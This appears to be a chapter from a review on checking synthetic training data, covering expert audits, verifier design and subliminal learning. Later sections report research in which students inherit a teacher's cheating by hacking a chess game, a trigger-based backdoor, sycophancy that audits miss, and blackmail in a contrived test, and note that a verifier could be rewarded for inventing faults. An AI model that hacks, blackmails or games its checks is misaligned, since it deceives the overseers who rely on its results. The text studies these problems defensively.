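Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen items that a pipeline accepted and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^300. At a p of 1 per cent, that is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, and it is smaller at higher error rates. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. When a check of n items finds no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which is about 3 per cent for 100 items and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. If the 300 items contain one error, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and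 with three errors it rises to about 2.6 per cent.

An audit of 300 items gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for a dataset of five million items as for one of 40,000. But a 1 per cent error rate in 40,000 items means 400 bad items, and a clean audit doesn't identify any of them. An audit of this size also has a 74 per cent chance (0.999^300) of missing a mistake that affects only one item in a thousand. These figures assume that the experts notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 80 per cent, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit rises to about 1.2 per cent.

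Audits of accepted items can turn up a lot, as they did with the questions from Nguyen and colleagues' pipeline and VeRA's harder problems.

An audit of accepted items can't measure false rejections, because the auditors never see the items the pipeline rejected. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) avoided this problem by having people judge a sample of items before any filtering. Their pipeline makes pairs of customer-service conversations, one of which is meant to be better in some respect, such as friendliness. A model writes instructions that steer the agent towards good, acceptable or bad behaviour, so the intended winner is set in advance. Two small models then judge each pair, and the pipeline discards it if either picks the intended loser. The finished pairs are for testing model judges, but a training pipeline could use the same kind of filter.

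Six people judged 150 unfiltered pairs, with three people to each pair. The table compares the pipeline's labels with the majority's choice.

| Pairs | Number | Labels that match the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 110 (73.3%) |
| Kept by the first judge | 114 | 96 (84.2%) |
| Kept by both judges | 104 | 88 (84.6%) |
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 14 (38.9%) |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 8 (80.0%) |

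The first judge removed 22 wrong labels and 14 correct ones. The second removed two wrong labels and eight correct ones, so it was hardly worth using, although ten pairs are too few to be sure. An audit of only the accepted pairs would not have shown that the judges removed correct labels.

Both judges accepted 16 pairs whose labels most of the human judges would have reversed. If that rate holds for the full dataset of 1,000 pairs, about 150 have doubtful labels. The true number could be higher, because 230 came from second and third attempts at pairs the filter had rejected, and the human judges saw only first attempts.

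### Sending experts the disagreements

In random audits, experts spend most of their time on good items. It seems more efficient to show them only the items on which automatic checks disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 3,000 of 10,000 items are bad. Three judges check them, and their errors are as correlated as those in Kohli's committee, where nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

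| Verdicts | Bad items | Good items |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 249 | 5,571 |
| The judges disagree | 877 | 1,151 |
| All three reject | 1,874 | 278 |

Suppose experts settle all 2,028 disputed items without a mistake. They recover 1,151 good items, which brings the dataset to 6,722 good items and 249 bad ones (3.6 per cent bad). A majority vote without experts would have accepted 424 bad items, or 6.0 per cent of the resulting dataset. Reviewing disagreements therefore helps, but it leaves the 249 bad items that all three judges accepted. A random audit of 300 unanimously accepted items would find about 13 bad ones. The developer would learn from these that the judges make some of the same mistakes, and might learn what kind, though most of the bad items would remain in the dataset.

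Real judges can share far more of their errors than this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two judges from different model families got the same 124 claims wrong. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them, so their disagreement would have flagged only the other nine. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 mistakes that a specialised judge made when grading essays, and five language models all repeated ten of them. Human raters sometimes disagreed about such items too, so a few of these "mistakes" may be matters of opinion.

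Unanimous agreement among the models can still be a reason to call in an expert if their answer differs from the stored one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied this rule to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every usable answer from three models was the same option, which differed from the stored answer. The paper sends these questions for human review first instead of correcting them automatically, because two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time. For the coat problem, the rule would catch a stored answer of $80 if all the models answered $75, but not if they all made the mistake that produced the $80.

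### Disputed items in SCI-Verifier

In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used disagreement review to build a dataset for a model that decides whether a scientific answer is equivalent to the reference answer. They collected more than 100,000 answers from eight models, covering mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. They also had models rewrite reference answers in equivalent forms.

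Five models judged each answer, and people reviewed only the answers on which the models disagreed, starting with the most disputed. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher assessed each one, and a third settled any disagreement. The paper gives two figures, 2,500 items chosen for human review and 5,000 reviewed, perhaps because 2,500 came from each of the two sources.

The human labels went mainly into the test set. Most of the 14,000 training items had labels from models alone, and Zheng and colleagues dropped those on which the models disagreed strongly. This is a cheap way to get mostly correct labels, but any mistake that all five models made went into the training set. Experts saw only disputed items, so the study provides no basis for estimating how many such mistakes there were.

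The resulting 8B verifier was 86.3 per cent accurate on the test set, compared with 84.9 per cent for GPT-5. That comparison favours the verifier, because Zheng and colleagues preferred test items on which the human experts had overruled the models, and the verifier's training data came from the same pipeline. On two benchmarks from other groups, the verifier and GPT-5 were about equal, at 93.0 and 91.8 per cent on one and 90.3 and 90.4 per cent on the other. A small verifier can evidently match a much larger model at this narrow task, even with few human labels.

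### DeepSeekMath-V2: from expert scores to automatic labels

A proof has no final answer to compare, so checking one takes much more expert time. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a verifier to do this checking instead. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model write candidate proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

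The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. Its training reward is:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gives 1, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the response isn't in the required format. Under this rule, the verifier can still earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. The experts therefore also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing faults lowers the reward.

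On a separate set of proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so the increase is weak evidence that the analyses improved.

As the proofs became harder, experts needed more time to label each one. The researchers first helped them by generating several analyses of each proof, so that the experts could review reported faults instead of searching for them. They then automated that review as well:

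1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the pipeline discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

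Suppose that n is 8, k is 2, and the solution being graded is the coat one that reaches $75 by subtracting $25 instead of 25 per cent. If two analyses identify the mistake, give a score of 0 and pass the checks, the solution is correctly labelled 0. If only one identifies it, the solution goes to an expert or is thrown away. If none does, the solution gets a score of 1 and becomes an example of good reasoning.

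More analyses make this last outcome less likely. If each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault, eight analyses will all miss it 17 per cent of the time, and 32 will all miss it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But extra analyses won't help if the verifier never detects that kind of fault. This risk grows during training because the same verifier rewards the model that writes the proofs, so the model can learn to make exactly the mistakes that the verifier overlooks.

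### How well the automatic labels matched the experts

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human annotation entirely. Shao, Luo and colleagues write that quality checks confirmed the labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't give the rate of agreement, the number of proofs checked, the number of expert labels used in training, or the values of n, m and k, so readers can't tell how often a flawed proof got a score of 1. Reporting an expert audit of a few hundred proofs with that score would have shown this.

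There is some indirect evidence that the verifier works. Experts graded the final model's best proofs from three competitions. They judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. According to Shao, Luo and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts. But the competitions had only 24 problems in total, and each proof was the best from a long search, while the training labels covered ordinary proofs. In another comparison, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but its own verifier did the grading.

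Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, used a similar design for university-level proofs and did publish its error rates. Experts labelled about 2,000 proofs, chosen because repeated runs of a verifier gave conflicting verdicts. The trained verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The table shows the verifier's performance on 94 held-out proofs as the researchers added one part of the method at a time.

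| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewarded for correct reasons as well | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| With more expert-labelled hard proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| With eight readings | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 |

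The third row supports the idea behind the meta-verifier, since rewarding sound reasons helped the verifier catch more invalid proofs. The fourth shows a side effect of sending experts the hardest cases. Most of those proofs were flawed, so a verifier trained on them learned to reject too many proofs. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs as the experts suggested and added about 1,200 repaired versions as valid examples.

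Even this verifier accepts 15 per cent of invalid proofs. If a tenth of the proofs it checks are valid, 63 per cent of those it accepts will be invalid. The test proofs were harder to judge than average, so it should do better on ordinary ones.

### Setting a limit on one kind of error

When valid solutions are rare, as they are for open research problems, experts may want to check everything that a verifier accepts. A false acceptance then wastes their time, while a false rejection could lose an important result. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore cap false rejections, for example at 5 per cent of valid solutions, and try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible within that limit. They call this verification "one-sided" because only false rejections have a fixed limit.

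If a share p of the solutions is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they find is:

reviews = 1 + ((1 − p) × false-acceptance rate) / (p × (1 − false-rejection rate))

Suppose 5 per cent of solutions are valid. Without a verifier, experts read an average of 20 solutions for each valid one. With a verifier that accepts 22.4 per cent of invalid solutions and rejects 4 per cent of valid ones, they read 5.4. If each solution took two and a half hours to check, as in *Hard2Verify*, the verifier would save about 37 hours per valid solution.

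The method, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from confirming them, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 does. One model examines the whole solution, then its parts, and lists possible errors. Another judges each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. A solution's score is the largest number of "serious" votes any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects solutions whose scores reach a threshold.

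The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the limit on false rejections was 5 per cent. The baseline is a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution.

| Dataset | Valid and invalid solutions | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 50 and 58 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad problems) | 37 and 163 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
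| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 and 59 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

These figures are optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. A developer wouldn't know the labels of new solutions in advance. The guarantee comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers set the threshold to reject at most one of 100 other valid Putnam solutions. If the true false-rejection rate were above 5 per cent, a result that good would occur less than 4 per cent of the time. On Putnam100, this threshold rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. The vote couldn't reject any invalid solutions under the same rule.

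The guarantee holds only for valid solutions that resemble the 100 used to set the threshold. People wrote those official solutions, whereas models wrote all the invalid solutions in Putnam100. Part of the result could therefore come from differences in style, and the verifier might reject more than 5 per cent of valid solutions written by models. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because OSVerify also did better than voting on Hard2Verify, where models wrote everything.

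Developers of training data would usually want to limit false acceptances instead, since a teacher can replace a rejected problem. They can use the same procedure in reverse, setting the threshold on items that experts have confirmed to be bad. It is hard to collect bad items that resemble those the verifier will check later, including ones with mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

Nie and colleagues also rechecked the expert labels in Hard2Verify and changed 5 of the 42 solutions labelled valid to invalid. A human expert confirmed the changes. One of these solutions claimed that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. Dividing a square into a top half and two bottom quarters disproves this. The original annotator and three rounds of review had missed the mistake, so automatic rechecking can improve even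 careful expert labels.

### Choosing which items experts see

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method in which a cheap model judges each item first and passes it to a stronger model if its confidence is below a threshold. The method sets the threshold using examples with human verdicts, which guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people. On one set of chatbot answers, it guaranteed more than 80 per cent agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80 per cent of items. A developer could send the remaining items to people, although the method itself doesn't.

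Confidence is a poor guide to mistakes that every model makes with confidence, so some of the experts' time should go to items that look safe. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to concentrate human labels on uncertain items and still get a valid estimate for the whole dataset. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the estimate becomes very noisy if the uncertainty scores are poor, and mixes in some uniform sampling to prevent this. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives a simple formula for the mixture:

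chance of review = τ × (chance based on uncertainty) + (1 − τ) × (budget / number of items)

Suppose τ is 0.5 and experts can review 300 of 10,000 items, so the average chance of review is 3 per cent. An item with three times the average uncertainty has a 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6 per cent chance of review. An item on which all the judges agree with full confidence still has a 1.5 per cent chance. To estimate the total number of errors, the developer weights each error found by 1 divided by its item's chance of review, then adds up the weights. An error in the uncertain item counts as about 17 errors, and one in the item the judges agreed on counts as about 67.

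Uncertainty also doesn't measure how much damage an error would do. One faulty checking program in *RESYN* could spoil about 40 problems, so an expert who reviews the program protects far more data than one who reviews a single problem. It makes sense for experts to review shared programs and grading instructions first, then divide their remaining hours between disputed items and a random sample of accepted ones. If the sample reveals a mistake that the judges share, the developer can search the whole dataset for it, which is usually a better use of time than settling another disagreement.

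## Can data that pass every check still carry a teacher's faults?

Most of the human and automatic checks described so far judge one item at a time, so they can miss a fault that no single item reveals. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. In preference leakage, a model judge overrates students trained on its own output or a related model's.

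### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the owl. The effect also occurred with code and step-by-step reasoning, and with misaligned teachers. Any list of numbers in the right format is a correct answer, so a correctness check would have passed all the training data.

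As a control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced the effect. The preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Replications have found effects of very different sizes. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Depending on the training method, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 to 87 per cent of the time. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

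### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, its weights move either towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs.

A model with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and acquiring the trait has raised the teacher's w₁ by 0.1. On any input, the teacher's output is now higher than the student's by 0.1 × x₁. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input:

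change in the student's w₁ = step size × 0.1 × x₁²

x₁² is never negative, so the student's w₁ moves in the same direction as the teacher's did, or doesn't change if x₁ is 0. The input doesn't have to be related to the trait.

The argument covers only one small step and doesn't show how far the student will move. It also fails if the student starts from different weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the teacher's change, so reducing the difference needn't reproduce that change.

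*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vector's effect on numbers differs from model to model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between models. A preference for an animal generally didn't transfer if its vector couldn't produce that preference in the untrained model.

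### How far the effect extends

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, whose size depends on the "rank". They found the strongest effects at medium ranks and none when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt.

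Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that the effect declined steadily as rank rose. Training all the weights could also transmit the trait, but needed orders of magnitude more data than low-rank training. More unique examples strengthened the effect, so a developer can't assume that a larger dataset is safer. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, although its dependence on the system prompt is a real limit.

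A preference for cats is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transmitted more serious traits:

- **Cheating:** They steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers without the trait.
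- **A backdoor**, which is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger: The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never otherwise.
- **A skill:** A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. Its student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while a control student stayed at 26.6.

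The chess and French students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. With ordinary text, the French backdoor needed 50 times as much data and was weaker. The counting student, however, trained on ordinary text. A second version of that experiment reached 59.8 per cent, while the best single steering vector reached 48.8 per cent, so Blank and colleagues' explanation may not cover every trait.

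### Transfer between different models

Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5 per cent against 9.3 for its control. Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects in thousands of training runs on small models. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

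| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are not necessary for a teacher's faults to pass to a student, but they make a large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training the student for so long that its general language ability was damaged.

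On-policy distillation was less selective, passing a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include animal names even when the student's text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation in one test between two Pythia models of different sizes, almost none of the preference passed.

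A model used to filter training data can also pass on a trait, even if it writes none of the data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. They scored each pair by how much an instruction such as "respond in Spanish" increased a model's preference for the better answer, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on these pairs answered in Spanish, although the pairs contained no Spanish, and such effects passed between model families. The researchers selected for these traits deliberately.

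In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student received only a judge's scores for lists of invented words or numbers that the student had written. The judge's favourite animal influenced the student in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, about 7 per cent in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another model family.

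A commercial model shows signs of something similar. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two faults in a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher that wrote its fine-tuning data. Having another teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the faults, but deleting those prompts did not. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they consider. Another is that the filters missed mild examples of the faults in the data.

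### Would teachers from several families help?

These experiments pair one teacher with one student, so any advice about mixing teachers is inference. They do support choosing a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. That matters more than the number of teachers, because if one of five teachers shares the student's base model, its fifth of the data could still transmit a trait.

Mixing in the other four-fifths could strengthen the trait instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that data with little effect on its own could create a backdoor once they added clean data. This happened only when the harmful examples had a recognisable feature that the clean ones lacked. A teacher's distinctive style might be such a feature, though nobody has tested this.

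Mixing families also can't remove traits that the families share, just as voting can't remove errors that a committee's members have in common. Avoiding related teachers can also make teaching less effective, since a teacher whose reasoning suits the student often teaches it better. Methods such as SOAR and R-Zero start the teacher and student from the same model. If training gives the teacher a fault, such as writing the same kind of problem repeatedly, this shared starting point means the student could in principle be especially prone to picking up other effects of that training too. This is also untested, and SOAR's students learn by reinforcement learning on the teacher's problems, which may transmit less than imitation does.

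### Judges that favour their own students

Preference leakage affects how developers measure a student as well as how they train it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the three models judge the students' answers against each other. For each pair of students, they calculated:

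excess = (win rate from the student's own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

A student's excess is the amount by which its own teacher's preference for its answers exceeds the average of the two teachers' preferences, divided by that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60 per cent of the time and Gemini prefers them 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the excess is 10/50, or 20 per cent. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20 per cent, so the score is 20 per cent.

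With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 per cent, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38 between evenly matched students. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Author trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
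| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

The judges in the last row were also older and probably weaker, which could explain some of the drop. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero (−0.1 per cent with one student model and 1.7 per cent with another). Either could still be biased when judging the other's student, because the score measures only disagreement between the two judges, and a bias they share cancels out.

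The judges mostly failed to identify answers from their own students. A small classifier trained to do this picked the right student among three 82.4 per cent of the time, so the students had evidently learned recognisable patterns. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It also increased with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no safe threshold.

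A model's bias can affect a pipeline twice if the model filters the training data and later grades the student, as Gemma did for the school word problems in *EDUMATH*. Li, Sun and colleagues tested a similar setup by having each model choose the better of two answers for training instead of writing the answers itself. The score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent when students imitated answers the model had written.

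They also tried several remedies on answers that people had already compared. They measured bias as how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a student trained on GPT output, minus how often it wrongly preferred the other model.

| Remedy | Bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changing the judge's instructions | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
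| Calibration on a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made much difference, and it requires extra examples to measure the bias. In a separate test, rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent for Llama and Gemini.

### Testing the student

Even if the data looks clean, a developer can look for a teacher's faults in the student. The most informative comparison is with a control student that has the same base model, prompts and training settings but learns from another teacher's answers. A difference between the two students points to the teacher as the cause, as it did in the chess experiment. If the developer replaces the student with a cheaper model from another family, the test could miss a trait that only the real student would acquire.

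The choice of test questions also affects which faults are found. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions. They recommend asking both direct and open-ended questions. Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing with the system prompts used in training as well as those that users will encounter. Even these tests may miss a backdoor, since the French-speaking students behaved normally on every prompt without a female name. Changing the training recipe can also bring out an effect that earlier tests missed. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), adding random tokens to the system prompt in training and testing produced subliminal learning in Llama models that had shown little of it.

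To catch preference leakage, the developer can score the student with a judge unrelated to any of its teachers or filters, and have people compare a sample of answers. If the student leads only under a related judge, the lead probably reflects that judge's preferences more than the student's ability.

Other tests examine the student's internals, so the developer doesn't have to guess the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's activations before and after training can expose the new behaviour. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. But these students had trained on narrow data that carried one simple trait, whereas an ordinary training run changes a model in many ways at once.

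More complex behaviour is harder to detect. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), students acquired about 63 per cent of their teacher's sycophancy, a tendency to agree with false claims, even though the training excluded words that signal agreement or correction. Four kinds of audit failed to detect the sycophancy in two model families. Madl recommends controls on the teacher and the training pipeline for such behaviour, because no test of the finished student was reliable.
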